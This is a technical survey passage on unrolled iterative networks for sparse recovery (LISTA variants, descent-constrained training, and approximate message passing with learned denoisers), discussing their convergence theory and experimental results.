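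In the two-column example, $L_S=1$ if only the first column is in use, so the step can be 1 instead of 0.5. From $(0.76,\,0)$, ISTA moves to $(0.78,\,0)$, while the longer step reaches the solution, $(0.8,\,0)$. But from $(0.4,\,0)$, the longer step gives $(0.8,\,0.28)$. The second column is now in use, so the argument for the longer step no longer applies. Ablin and colleagues first designed an algorithm that checks whether the longer step brings in a new column and, if it does, returns to $1/L$.

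The gain depends on how sparse the estimates are. Take a large random dictionary with $r$ columns per measurement, and a random set $S$ with $q$ columns per measurement. From a limit that Ablin and colleagues give, the step $1/L_S$ is longer than $1/L$ by the factor

$$\frac{L}{L_S}\approx\Big(\frac{1+\sqrt r}{1+\sqrt q}\Big)^2 .$$

With $r=4$, the step can be 4.3 times as long when 5% of the columns are in use ($q=0.2$), but only 2.25 times as long when 25% are ($q=1$).

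Calculating $L_S$ for every input and iteration takes a lot of computation, so SLISTA learns one step size per layer. In a 20-layer example, Ablin and colleagues found that most learned steps lay between $1/L_S$ and $2/L_S$. Steps below $2/L_S$ still lower the objective $F$ if the set of columns doesn't grow. But because each layer uses the same step for every input while $L_S$ varies, the step may be long enough to raise $F$ for an input with an unusually dense solution.

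Ablin and colleagues compared SLISTA with LISTA on problems with 64 measurements and 256 columns, using a random dictionary and one made of handwritten digits. They scaled $\lambda$ so that the solution is all zeros once $\lambda$ reaches 1. At $\lambda=0.8$, where solutions are very sparse, SLISTA came closest to the minimum of $F$ on both dictionaries. At $\lambda=0.1$, LISTA did better on both, since steps can't be lengthened as much when solutions are less sparse. LISTA contains every SLISTA network as a special case, so its worse result at $\lambda=0.8$ must come from the difficulty of training so many weights.

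A network made entirely of ISTA steps can still fail to solve the Lasso. In *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery*, Nagahisa, Hayakawa and Iiguni (2025) trained only the step sizes of 120 ISTA iterations, with 210 noisy measurements, 300 unknowns and a fixed $\lambda$. Networks trained on the Lasso objective reached nearly the same solution as ISTA in fewer iterations. Networks trained to match the true signal ended closer to it than ISTA did, but they did not minimize the Lasso objective.

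Both versions have the Lasso solution as a fixed point of every layer, so the fixed-point test cannot distinguish them. They differ in their step sizes. When Nagahisa and colleagues trained on the true signal, the steps were large for about 20 layers and small afterwards. The network seems to move quickly towards the signal and then almost stop before it reaches the Lasso solution. This fits Chen and colleagues' theorem, although the theorem assumes noiseless data. The threshold in this design is $\lambda$ times the step size, so it can vanish only if the step size does.

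A designer can avoid this by training the thresholds separately. *Unrolled RF Holographic Imaging* (2026), which reconstructs images from radio measurements, trains one step size and one threshold parameter per layer. An existing ISTA program can use the trained values directly. Each layer can have its own $\lambda$, so the program may move through a sequence of different Lasso problems, but that sequence can be read from the trained values.

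### ALISTA and the wrong matrix for the Lasso

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, took the matrix out of training by computing it from the dictionary in advance. They choose $W$ to minimize the sum of the squared entries of $W^\top A$, subject to $w_j^\top a_j=1$ for every column. Training then sets only a step size $\gamma_k$ and a threshold $\theta_k$ for each layer:

$$x_{k+1}=S_{\theta_k}\big(x_k-\gamma_kW^\top(Ax_k-y)\big).$$

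Each $w_j$ is a detector that responds with 1 to its own column and as little as possible to the others. With no noise and $\gamma_k=1$, the correction removes each coefficient's error but adds small false responses caused by errors in the other coefficients. Where the true coefficient is zero, a large enough threshold removes these responses. The false responses shrink as the overall error shrinks, so the threshold can shrink too.

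On the 250-by-500 problem, ALISTA had 32 trainable parameters across 16 layers. It recovered signals about as well as the best LISTA variants and clearly better than LISTA itself. Training took 6 minutes, versus about an hour and a half for a LISTA variant with learned matrices. Liu, Chen and colleagues also proved that, under some conditions on the weights, such networks cannot converge faster than linearly, except with small probability. Learning the matrices can therefore improve at most the constant in the linear rate.

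But when Ablin and colleagues trained ALISTA on the Lasso objective, it did not converge to the minimum. The weight-coupling proof explains the failure, because it requires $W$ to be a multiple of $A$. Solving ALISTA's minimization problem shows what the network does instead. If $AA^\top$ is invertible, the solution is

$$w_j=\frac{(AA^\top)^{-1}a_j}{a_j^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}a_j}.$$

Apart from a separate step size for each coefficient, the correction is therefore a gradient step on

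$$\tfrac12(y-Ax)^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}(y-Ax)$$

in place of the Lasso's $\tfrac12\|y-Ax\|^2$. Both expressions are zero for exactly the same $x$, namely those that reproduce the data perfectly. When the data have no noise and the thresholds vanish, the change therefore does no harm. It even helps, because the new expression curves equally in all the directions that affect the data, and ISTA is slow when the curvature is uneven. With a penalty that stays positive, however, the two expressions lead to different solutions.

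In the two-column example, $W^\top A$ is the identity, so ALISTA with a fixed step size and threshold converges to a solution that shrinks each positive true coefficient by $\theta/\gamma$. The Lasso with $\lambda=0.2$ shrinks the coefficient by 0.2 when the data vector equals the first column, but shrinks each coefficient by only 0.11 when the data vector equals the sum of both columns. No single value of $\theta/\gamma$ gives both, so ALISTA runs a close relative of ISTA that solves a different problem from the Lasso.

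### What the early layers do

Neither theorem constrains the first few layers, where LISTA gains most of its speed. *Understanding Trainable Sparse Coding via Matrix Factorization* (Moreau and Bruna, 2016) offers an explanation of what these layers do differently.

ISTA's upper bound on the squared error is a round bowl, with the same curvature $L$ in every direction. A bowl that followed the true curvature, given by $A^\top A$, would allow faster progress, but minimizing it together with the penalty would no longer split into one small problem per coefficient. Moreau and Bruna's compromise is to rotate the coordinates with a matrix $U$, so that $A^\top A\approx U^\top DU$ for some diagonal matrix $D$, and to apply soft-thresholding in the rotated coordinates. This works well only if the rotation hardly changes the sum of absolute values, which is what the penalty measures. They prove that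 one such step satisfies

$$F(x_{k+1})-F(x^\star)\le\tfrac12\|R\|\,\|x_k-x^\star\|^2+\delta(x^\star)-\delta(x_{k+1}),$$

where $R=U^\top DU-A^\top A$ is the error in the curvature (which must not be negative in any direction) and $\delta(x)=\lambda(\|Ux\|_1-\|x\|_1)$ is the error in the penalty.

Reducing one error can increase the other. In the two-column example, a rotation by 45 degrees makes $A^\top A$ exactly diagonal, but it raises the sum of absolute values of $(1,\,0)$ from 1 to 1.41. The curvature term shrinks with the square of the distance to the solution, while the penalty term shrinks only in proportion to that distance. A rotation that fits the curvature therefore helps far from the solution, but close to it the best choice is no rotation, which gives an ordinary ISTA step.

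Moreau and Bruna then trained a network whose layers had to take this rotated form. It did nearly as well as LISTA on random dictionaries and on images. They also built a dictionary from Fourier waves, for which any rotation that fits the curvature severely distorts the penalty. With this dictionary, both networks gained from a better first step, but after four layers they were no better than ISTA. But on images of handwritten digits, 12 trained layers matched more than 1,000 iterations of ISTA. In the experiments with random dictionaries, the last layers behaved like ISTA steps and no longer sped up convergence.

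This evidence is indirect because it compares the two networks' performance, not their weights. If the explanation is right, LISTA is fast because its early layers depart from ISTA. The rotated step can also raise $F$ when the penalty error falls, so those layers lose ISTA's guarantee of descent.

### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems are about the limit of infinite depth and don't constrain any finite number of layers, so they can't be used to infer the weights of a ten-layer LISTA. For example, attaching infinitely many ISTA layers to the end of any ten-layer network produces a network that converges to the Lasso solution, because ISTA converges from any starting point. The deep layers of the combined network have the predicted weights, but the first ten can have any weights.

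The theorems also assume convergence, which training does not ensure. *Learned iterative networks* (2025), a survey of unrolled networks for image reconstruction, criticizes many papers for wrongly claiming that more unrolled iterations bring the output closer to the minimizer. The theorems also require convergence to be uniform over a class of inputs, whereas training reduces the average error over a sample. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) therefore presents Chen and colleagues' result as a condition that LISTA networks must meet to work for all sparse signals. A network that only has to work for photographs does not have to meet that condition.

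Some conditions apply to single layers. For a LISTA variant that learns its dictionary, Massoli, Louizos and Behboodi (2024) proved in *Variational Learning ISTA* a bound on the error after each layer in terms of the error before it. If the threshold is large enough compared with the current error and the error in the learned dictionary, the layer produces no false nonzero coefficients. A second condition, on the step size and the similarity of the columns, determines whether the part of the error inherited from the previous layer shrinks. One could check these conditions on a ten-layer network when the true signals are known. They are sufficient but not necessary, so a layer that violates them may still work.

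Later extensions also focus on convergence. Shlezinger and colleagues describe a similar relation between the weights, again with linear convergence, for networks that recover several sparse signals together. They also report that ALISTA can converge faster than linearly with momentum and settings that depend on the input. The earlier limit on speed still holds, because it applies to layers without momentum whose settings are the same for every input.

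If all layers share the same parameters, those parameters are already the infinite-depth limit, so the theorems apply to every layer. A tied network of the kind Ablin and colleagues study can converge to Lasso solutions only if its layer is exactly ISTA with some step size. No tied LISTA can converge to the true signal for every sparse signal. Chen and colleagues' theorem would require its threshold to be zero, which would make the output a linear function of the data, and no linear function can recover 500 unknown coefficients from 250 measurements, even if each signal has only one nonzero coefficient.

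## Learned sparse coding: trained layers that make no steady progress

The convergence theorems place almost no constraints on the layers of a ten-layer LISTA. Experiments by Hadou and colleagues show that such a network can output the right Lasso solution even though most of its layers make almost no progress towards it.

Their unrolled gradient descent, which wandered before jumping to the answer at the end, already behaves like this. Layer $l$ computes

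$$x_l=x_{l-1}-N_l(x_{l-1},\,y),$$

where $N_l$ is a small neural network that replaces the gradient and its step size. Since this design keeps nothing of the gradient formula, the wandering is perhaps unsurprising. LISTA keeps more of its source algorithm, including the soft-thresholding, so it makes a better test.

### LISTA on photographs

Hadou and colleagues trained and tested LISTA on 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs. Each image gives a data vector of 1,024 entries, and the dictionary was a random matrix with 1,228 columns. They ran 10,000 iterations of ISTA on every image, with $\lambda=0.5$, and treated the result as the Lasso solution. They then trained a network of ten LISTA layers, each with its own matrices and thresholds, to match these solutions, using 32,000 images for training and another 10,000 for testing. The network started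 from random coefficients rather than zero.

The final output was essentially correct, but nearly all the progress happened in the first and last layers. Across the middle layers, the distance to the solution and the Lasso objective hardly changed. The sum of absolute coefficients, which the Lasso penalizes, had almost the same distribution after the ninth layer as after the first.

Hadou and colleagues attribute the unchanged sum to the loss, which measures only squared distance and has no term for sparsity. That explanation seems incomplete. The targets are Lasso solutions, so the loss does reward sparsity, but only at the last layer.

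The network clearly fails the test of layerwise descent, at least if the test requires steady progress, but its middle layers may still contribute. They could be rearranging the coefficients into a form from which the last layer can compute the answer, and measuring the distance to the solution would not reveal this. Removing the middle layers and retraining the rest would help show whether the network needs them.

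### Better images without a falling objective

The second experiment in the same paper fills in a blank square of 24 by 24 pixels at the centre of face photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. The source algorithm alternates between two steps. The first is a gradient step that makes the image agree with the visible pixels. The second uses an invertible neural network to translate the image into a code in which likely faces lie near the origin, shrinks this code, and translates it back. The objective is the mismatch on the visible pixels plus a multiple of the squared length of the code.

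The unrolled version has five layers, each with its own step size, amount of shrinkage and invertible network. Hadou and colleagues trained it to make the final image match the original. The images improved from layer to layer, but the length of the code went up and down, and the objective did not fall steadily. The improvement in the images is therefore not enough to show that the network works like its source algorithm.

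This is weaker evidence than the LISTA result because each layer has its own invertible network. The codes of two layers are therefore in different coordinates, and some of the fluctuation may come only from that difference.

### Training every layer to make progress

The remedy is to add a descent constraint for each layer to the training problem. In the LISTA experiment the constraint is

$$\mathbb E\,\|x_l-x^\star\|\le(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb E\,\|x_{l-1}-x^\star\|,$$

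with $\varepsilon=0.05$. The distance to the solution, averaged over inputs, has to fall by at least 5% in every layer. Over ten layers this would still leave 60% of the initial distance, so the network also needs the usual loss on its final output. When the solutions are unknown, the constraint can instead require the gradient of the objective to shrink. The face network has two constraints of this kind per layer, one for the visible pixels and one for the code.

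Training handles the constraints by giving each layer a weight $\mu_l\ge0$, called a dual variable, and minimizing

$$\mathbb E\,\|x_K-x^\star\|^2+\sum_l\mu_l\big(\mathbb E\,\|x_l-x^\star\|-(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb E\,\|x_{l-1}-x^\star\|\big).$$

After each update of the network, $\mu_l$ rises if layer $l$ violates its constraint and falls, though never below zero, if the layer satisfies it with a margin. The penalty on a layer therefore keeps growing until the layer satisfies its constraint.

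Hadou and colleagues also add noise to the input of each layer during training, with less in later layers. Each layer then has to make progress from many different points, not just from where the previous layer usually stops.

With these changes, LISTA's distance to the solution, its objective and its sum of absolute coefficients all fell gradually, and the final output was as good as before. The unrolled gradient descent, which had missed the optimum after a disturbance to its third step, now reached it. In the face network, the code now shrank from layer to layer and the objective fell.

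The constraints make the layers progress steadily again, but they don't make them perform the algorithm's operations. Hadou and colleagues allow directions other than the gradient because these can be faster. The constraints also don't make the solution a fixed point. In the two-layer example, they rule out the network $(-1,\,2,\,3)$, whose distance to the answer goes from 1 to 2 and then to 0. But they allow $(0.585,\,0.585,\,0.657)$, whose distance goes from 1 to 0.415 to 0, and repeating that network's second layer still moves the estimate away from the answer, toward 1.585.

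In one variant, Hadou and colleagues left the first layer unconstrained, hoping to keep LISTA's large first step and have the other layers descend from there. The first layer instead moved away from the solution and raised the objective, while the others descended. They infer that an unconstrained layer's direction is largely arbitrary.

I̶t̶ may be simpler than that.

The constraint compares each layer with the one before it, so a bad first output makes the second layer's constraint easier to satisfy. In ordinary LISTA, which has no constraints, the first layer moved towards the solution. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) limits how bad the first output can be by also requiring the first layer's loss to be below a fixed value.

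They apply the same method to transformers, including some not derived from an optimization algorithm. One is RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model, which they trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Without constraints, its loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at the nineteenth, but with constraints it fell smoothly across the layers. Since RoBERTa has no source algorithm, steady descent after this kind of training can't be evidence that a network runs one.

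### What the constraints guarantee

The proofs start from a general result about training with constraints. Under some assumptions, each layer satisfies its constraint with probability $1-\delta$, up to a small error $\zeta$ that shrinks with more training data. The constraint applies to an average over inputs, so a layer can satisfy it and still move away from the solution on some inputs.

From this, Hadou and colleagues prove a form of convergence for the version that constrains the gradient. Let $M$ be the largest possible length of the gradient. As the number of layers grows, the smallest gradient reached so far has an average length of at most

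$$\frac1\varepsilon\Big(\zeta+\frac{\delta M}{1-\delta}\Big).$$

The outputs of the network's layers keep returning to a region near an optimum, infinitely often if the network has infinitely many layers. They may leave the region in between, and the theorem does not limit how far away they get.

A more direct proof would require every layer to satisfy its constraint. If each of ten layers independently had a 90% chance of doing so, all ten would satisfy their constraints only about 35% of the time.

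*Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* avoids this problem by allowing layers to fail and tracking the average error. Let $V_k$ be the error after layer $k$, and suppose that it can never exceed $M$. A layer that satisfies its constraint multiplies the average error by at most $\beta$, which is $1-\varepsilon$ in the notation above. After a layer that fails, the error is still at most $M$. Leaving out $\zeta$, this gives

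$$\mathbb E[V_k]\le(1-\delta)\,\beta\,\mathbb E[V_{k-1}]+\delta M .$$

With $\delta=0.1$, $\beta=0.5$, $M=1$ and an initial error of 1, the bound falls to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.26, and eventually settles at 0.18. The layers after a failure shrink the error again, so the effects of failures don't accumulate. But if those layers shrink the error slowly, the bound stays high. With $\beta=0.95$, the rate in the LISTA experiment, it settles at 0.69.

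A failure in the last layer is also a problem, since no later layer can repair it. The 10% is the value of $\delta$, which in the underlying theory is the chance that the training sample misrepresents the full range of inputs, not the share of inputs on which a layer fails. A finished network either satisfies a given average constraint or doesn't, so the bound describes an average over possible training samples as well as over inputs.

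### Shifted inputs

Descent might also help a network cope with inputs unlike its training data. To test this, Hadou and colleagues added noise to the test images and computed the new Lasso solutions with ISTA. The constrained LISTA's error grew slowly as the noise increased. Ordinary LISTA's error was larger at every noise level, and the gap widened. The constrained face network also got worse more slowly than the unconstrained one.

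The noise added during training could have caused this gain, so Hadou and colleagues trained an ordinary LISTA with the same noise. This made it more robust to noise inside the network but hardly any more robust to changed images. They attribute the gain entirely to the constraints. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they did not test a network with constraints but no training noise, and they report that the noise helps when combined with constraints.

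They also prove that the descent constraints continue to hold on shifted inputs, up to an extra error proportional to the distance between the old and new distributions. This limits how much descent a constrained network can lose, but it doesn't show that the network will do better than an unconstrained one. The results for transformers are mixed. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues tested three models on removing noise from videos, using three datasets. At unfamiliar noise levels, the constraints improved results in five of the nine cases, made little difference in three and slightly worsened results in one.

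### Problems with limits on the solution

Hadou and Ribeiro extended the method in *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* to problems whose solutions must satisfy limits, such as a minimum data rate for each user of a radio network. Their source algorithm, dual ascent, sets a penalty for breaking each limit. It finds the best solution under the current penalties, raises the penalty for every limit that this solution breaks, lowers the penalty for limits it meets with room to spare, and repeats.

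For example, suppose we minimize $\tfrac12x^2$ subject to $x\ge1$. With a multiplier $p$ on the shortfall $1-x$, we minimize $\tfrac12x^2+p\,(1-x)$, which gives $x=p$. The shortfall is then $1-p$, so a step size of 0.5 gives the update $p\leftarrow p+0.5\,(1-p)$. Starting from 0, $p$ goes to 0.5, then 0.75, and approaches 1, where $x$ just meets the constraint.

The unrolled version uses two neural networks. One finds the best solution for given Lagrange multipliers, and the other updates the multipliers, calling the first network at each of its layers. Neither network contains the formulas of dual ascent. Only the division into two tasks and the descent constraints remain from the algorithm. These constraints require the first network to shrink the gradient at each layer and the second to reduce the violation of the limits. An earlier version, *Unrolled Graph Neural Networks for Constrained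 Optimization*, required the second network to shrink the values of all the limits, including those with room to spare. Those values need not be zero at the solution, so counting only violations makes more sense.

Hadou and Ribeiro tested the networks on 100 quadratic problems, each with 1,000 variables and 812 limits. With descent constraints, the average violation was 0.024%, compared with 0.553% without them. The largest violations averaged 1.4% with the constraints and 12% without. Here the descent constraints improved the final answer, whereas in LISTA they had changed only the path to it. The unconstrained networks came closer to the optimal objective value, with a gap of 3.3% against 4.3%, but a good value is easier to reach if the solution may break the limits.

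The other test set the power of 100 radio transmitters. Six layers of the price network did about as well as 600 iterations of dual ascent, and the descent constraints reduced the average violation from 0.153 to 0.06. However, the setting for the first network allowed its gradient to grow by 5% per layer. The convergence theorem requires the gradient to shrink, so the theorem can't explain this result.

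### Why other LISTA networks improve gradually

The flat middle layers seem to contradict Chen and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that LISTA's output gradually improves from layer to layer, but the two experiments differ in many ways.

| | Chen and colleagues | Hadou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 10 |
| Starting point | Zero | Random |
| Data | Artificial sparse signals | Photographs |
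| Dictionary | 250 by 500 | 1,024 by 1,228 |
| Target | True signal | Lasso solution |
| Training | Layer by layer, with joint adjustment | All layers together, plus two gradual schedules |

One possible explanation is that the trained layers lack weight coupling, the relation $W_2=I-W_1A$ that deep layers must approach if the network is to converge. Hadou and colleagues mention that LISTA converges less well without it. But Chen and colleagues saw gradual improvement without building the relation in, so building it in isn't necessary, at least on their data. Nobody has reported whether doing so would be enough for the middle layers to make steady progress on the photographs.

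The training schedule seems a more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues trained each new layer alone and then together with all the earlier ones, at lower learning rates. After each new layer, they cut the learning rates of the existing layers to 30% of their previous values. By the time they added the sixteenth layer, the first layer's learning rate was less than a ten-millionth of its original value. Early layers therefore stayed close to the weights they had learned when they produced the output. Shlezinger and colleagues also expect sequential training to preserve descent better than a loss that sums the errors of all layers, which gives the intermediate layers more freedom.

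Hadou and colleagues tested this explanation directly by training LISTA both incrementally and one layer at a time. The middle layers still made little or no progress in either case, which is surprising because layer-by-layer training optimizes each layer's own output. Their schedules were not identical to the one Chen and colleagues used, but gradual training alone is evidently not enough to produce steady progress on the photographs.

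Neither group varied the starting point, which could matter a great deal. The dictionary for the photographs has 204 more columns than rows, so there are at least 204 independent directions in which the coefficients can change without affecting $Ax$. ISTA's gradient step never moves the coefficients in these directions; only soft-thresholding does. For a random dictionary of this size, $L$ is about 4,500, which makes the threshold about 0.0001. The random start has a component of length about 14 in these directions, and ten iterations of ISTA would change it by less than 0.04, so ISTA itself would still be far from the solution.

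A LISTA layer with a suitable $W_2$ can remove this component in one step. This may be why the first layer makes so much progress, though it doesn't explain why the next eight make so little. Starting from zero avoids the problem because the component is then absent.

The data and the target may also explain the result, but neither explanation has been tested. Chen and colleagues' artificial signals were sparse by design. There is no particular reason to expect a photograph to be sparse in a random dictionary, so its Lasso solution probably has many more nonzero coefficients, which makes the problem harder for a method that relies on sparsity. Chen and colleagues also trained LISTA on patches of photographs, with a dictionary learned from such patches, but they reported only the quality of the final images. Repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment from a zero start, and then with artificial sparse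 signals, would separate the effect of the starting point from that of the data.

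## Approximate message passing: a case where training recovers the algorithm

For LISTA to converge, only its deep layers must approach ISTA. Approximate message passing (AMP) is another iterative algorithm for recovering a signal from noisy linear measurements, and networks built from it can return to the original algorithm much more completely. Under the right conditions, training gives every layer the settings that theory prescribes, even if some of the weights start at random.

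### How AMP works

AMP estimates a signal $x_{\text{true}}$ with $n$ entries from $m$ measurements $y=Ax_{\text{true}}+w$. The standard theory assumes that the entries of $A$ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/m$, and that each entry of the noise $w$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Starting from $x_0=0$ and $v_0=y$, each iteration computes

$$r_k=x_k+A^\top v_k,\qquad x_{k+1}=f_k(r_k),$$

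$$v_{k+1}=y-Ax_{k+1}+\frac nm\,\langle f_k'(r_k)\rangle\,v_k .$$

The first step corrects the estimate using the residual $v_k$. The second applies a scalar denoiser $f_k$ to each entry separately, which takes the noisy number and returns a better guess at the coefficient behind it. The third computes the new residual and adds a multiple of the old one, called the Onsager term, an idea from statistical physics. The angle brackets stand for an average over the entries. Without the Onsager term, AMP with soft-thresholding as the denoiser would be ISTA with a step size of 1.

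Soft-thresholding has slope 1 where its output is nonzero and slope 0 elsewhere, so the Onsager term is the old residual times the number of nonzero coefficients divided by $m$. With 50 nonzero coefficients and 250 measurements, AMP adds a fifth of the old residual.

In the denoiser's first input, $r_0=A^\top y$, each entry is the true coefficient plus many small, nearly independent contributions from the other coefficients and the noise, so its error is roughly Gaussian. But the next estimate, $x_1$, already depends on $A$. Multiplying by $A$ and $A^\top$ again feeds part of each entry's error back into that entry, and the errors stop behaving like fresh noise. The Onsager term cancels this feedback. *AMP-Inspired Deep Networks for Sparse Linear Inverse Problems* (Borgerding, Schniter and Rangan, 2016) reports that, partway through a run, the errors entering the denoiser had heavy tails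 in ISTA but were Gaussian in AMP.

### Predicting the noise at each step

In the limit of large $m$ and $n$, with their ratio fixed, every entry of $r_k$ behaves like $X+\tau_kZ$. Here $X$ is a random coefficient of the signal, $Z$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\tau_k$ is the noise level. A recursion called state evolution predicts that level:

$$\tau_0^2=\sigma^2+\frac nm\,\mathbb E[X^2],\qquad \tau_{k+1}^2=\sigma^2+\frac nm\,\mathbb E\big[(f_k(X+\tau_kZ)-X)^2\big].$$

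The noise in the next step is the measurement noise plus a multiple of the current estimate's squared error, so a problem with hundreds of unknowns reduces to a calculation on a single number.

In one example, AMP estimates 500 coefficients from 250 measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2=2\cdot10^{-5}$. Each coefficient is nonzero with probability 0.1, and the nonzero ones are drawn from a standard Gaussian. The noise in the first denoiser's input has a standard deviation of 0.45. With well-chosen denoisers, this falls to about 0.005 once AMP has converged, barely above the measurement noise of 0.0045.

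Bayes AMP uses the denoiser with the smallest squared error at each noise level, which is the average of $X$ given the noisy value:

$$f_k^*(r)=\mathbb E[X\mid X+\tau_kZ=r].$$

If every coefficient is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, this is $\tanh(r/\tau_k^2)$. An input of 0.5 gives 0.46 when $\tau_k=1$ but 0.96 when $\tau_k=0.5$, because with less noise the input is stronger evidence that the coefficient is 1.

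*The estimation error of general first order methods* (Celentano, Montanari and Wu, 2020) derives a lower bound on the error of first-order methods, which use the data matrix only by multiplying vectors by it or its transpose. Bayes AMP attains this bound in the high-dimensional limit, for any fixed number of iterations. *Statistically Optimal First Order Algorithms* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) gives a simpler proof that covers more kinds of data.

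For several problems, researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm does better than Bayes AMP. The newest evidence is in *Degree-o(n) optimality of Approximate Message Passing* (Fu, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which studies the recovery of a matrix $\theta\theta^\top$ from a noisy copy, where $\theta$ has $n$ entries. The paper proves that, under a stability condition that holds at almost every signal strength, no polynomial in the data beats Bayes AMP if its degree grows more slowly than $n$. Polynomials of degree around $\log n$ are thought to do as well as any fast algorithm on problems like this one, so the result covers much higher degrees than it should need to, but the conjecture remains open. At some signal strengths, an estimator with unlimited computing time is more accurate than Bayes AMP. In tensor PCA, a related problem where the data form an array with more than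 two dimensions, low-degree polynomials also do better than AMP.

### Learning the denoisers from data

Bayes AMP requires the distribution of the signal, which users often don't know. *Unrolled denoising networks provably learn optimal Bayesian inference* (Karan, Shah and colleagues, 2024) unrolls AMP and replaces each denoiser with a small neural network. This network receives one entry of $r_k$ and an estimate of the noise level, $\|v_k\|/\sqrt m$. The matrices $A$ and $A^\top$ stay fixed, and the Onsager term uses the derivative of the learned denoiser. Every layer therefore keeps the form of an AMP step, and training determines only the denoiser.

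They trained the layers in order, each to minimize the squared distance between its own output and the true signal. They started each new denoiser as a copy of the previous one, then adjusted the layers jointly. When they instead trained all the layers at once on the final output, the network got stuck with poor denoisers.

Their theorem covers Gaussian matrices and signals whose entries are independent draws from one distribution (a product prior). This distribution must have mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and it must satisfy a smoothness condition once noise is added. With enough neurons, training examples and steps of gradient descent, the trained network's error approaches that of Bayes AMP as the dimension grows. The number of neurons and examples needed doesn't depend on the dimension.

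The proof relies on state evolution, under which the entries of $r_k$ behave like $X+\tau_kZ$. Training one layer therefore amounts to learning to predict a single number from a noisy copy, and known results on wide networks show that gradient descent can do this. An imperfect denoiser slightly raises the noise in the next layer, and the proof bounds how much that extra noise can degrade later layers.

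The theorem is stated in terms of error, but for a single layer a small excess error also means a nearly optimal denoiser. For any denoiser $f$ with input $r=X+\tau Z$,

$$\mathbb E[(f(r)-X)^2]=\mathbb E[(f^*(r)-X)^2]+\mathbb E[(f(r)-f^*(r))^2],$$

so the excess error is exactly the average squared difference from the best denoiser.

The theorem gives a very weak numerical guarantee. Its bound multiplies the training error, once per layer, by a factor that includes $1/\sigma^7$, which is about $3\cdot10^{16}$ at the noise level of the example above. The proof also assumes a new random matrix for every training example, whereas the experiments used the same matrix throughout.

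The experiments are more convincing. On the problem with 250 measurements and 500 sparse coefficients, the 15-layer network reached a relative squared error of −44.93 decibels, compared with −45.33 for Bayes AMP. Both errors are about 0.003%, but the network's is roughly 10% larger. With coefficients of 1 and $-1$ and much more noise, the network's error was 0.427, which is 1.3% lower than Bayes AMP's. In plots, the learned denoisers closely follow the optimal curves, but Karan and colleagues report no number for the distance between them.

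They also froze the denoisers and swapped in new Gaussian matrices, and the error hardly changed. LISTA would need retraining after such a swap. The learned denoisers evidently depend on the signal's distribution and not on the particular matrix used in training.

### Vector AMP and a random start

AMP itself is fragile. With soft-thresholding, it diverged when Borgerding and colleagues changed a Gaussian matrix to have a condition number of 15, meaning its largest singular value was 15 times its smallest. Vector AMP (VAMP) works for a much larger class of random matrices. It alternates between a linear estimator, which uses the singular value decomposition $A=USV^\top$ to combine the measurements with the current guess, and a scalar denoiser like AMP's. A correction after each estimator keeps its errors from carrying over into the other.

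Borgerding and colleagues unrolled VAMP and trained $U$, the singular values, $V$, the noise variance and the denoiser's parameters. They compared the trained network with "matched" VAMP, which is given the true signal distribution and noise level. The learned parameters agreed almost perfectly with the prescribed ones, so the network passes the parameter-match test. Its error was indistinguishable from that of matched VAMP on a Gaussian matrix and on matrices with condition numbers of 15 and 100.

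In these experiments $U$, the singular values and $V$ started at random, so the agreement can't come from weights that started at the algorithm's values and barely moved, as it might in LISTA's deep layers. The denoiser's formula did already have the right form for the signal, with only two free parameters. But a more flexible denoiser made of straight-line segments, without that form built in, was just as accurate.

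### Why training returns to the algorithm

Training minimizes the distance to the true signal, and Bayes AMP is the best first-order method by that measure. A network that keeps $A$ fixed and learns only denoisers is a first-order method, so it cannot beat Bayes AMP in the high-dimensional limit, whatever denoisers it learns.

This alone doesn't explain why training finds the same denoisers. In the earlier two-layer example, many sets of weights gave a perfect output. The Onsager term removes this freedom. Whatever denoiser a layer uses, the next layer receives the true signal plus Gaussian noise, and the amount of noise depends only on the previous layer's squared error. Less noise always allows a better estimate, so each layer helps the final output most by minimizing its own squared error, and only one function does that.

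In matrix recovery, the loss constrains the learned denoisers less, so they can look quite different from the optimal ones. Karan and colleagues trained a network to recover $xx^\top$ from a noisy copy, where $x$ has 1,024 entries. For roughly the first ten iterations, the estimates contained almost no information about the signal, and the learned denoisers had the same error as the optimal ones but completely different shapes. In later iterations, where the shape did affect the error, the learned denoisers matched the optimal ones.

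Training also departs from the algorithm when the algorithm is not optimal. Borgerding and colleagues unrolled AMP with soft-thresholding, which is not the best denoiser for their signals, and let training replace $A^\top$ with a free matrix $B$. The network needed 7 layers to reach an error of −34 decibels, while AMP needed 25 iterations. They write that it is unclear how to interpret the learned parameters. But at the layer they checked, the errors entering the denoiser still looked Gaussian, as they do in AMP.

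State evolution also makes it possible to train a denoiser without running the algorithm. Furudoi, Takahashi and Ochiai (2026), in *State-Evolution-based Score Matching for Generalized Approximate Message Passing*, did this for measurements that pass through a nonlinear distortion, such as clipping. The version of AMP for such problems needs a second denoiser, for which a formula exists only in a few cases. They generate training examples from the single-number model and train a network to predict noise they added, so the algorithm determines what the network should learn before training begins. They prove that if training is ideal, AMP with this network matches the exact algorithm in the high-dimensional limit.

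### Where extra parameters beat the algorithm

Bayes AMP is optimal for very large problems but can be improved on for small ones. Karan and colleagues shrank the problem while keeping two unknowns per measurement, and trained a matrix $B$ in place of $A^\top$ along with the denoisers. Averaged over five random matrices, the network beat Bayes AMP by 7% with 200 measurements, 16% with 150 and 37% with 100. These are percentages of the decibel values, so the gains are larger than they sound. If Bayes AMP reached −30 decibels, for instance, a 37% improvement would make the error about 13 times smaller.

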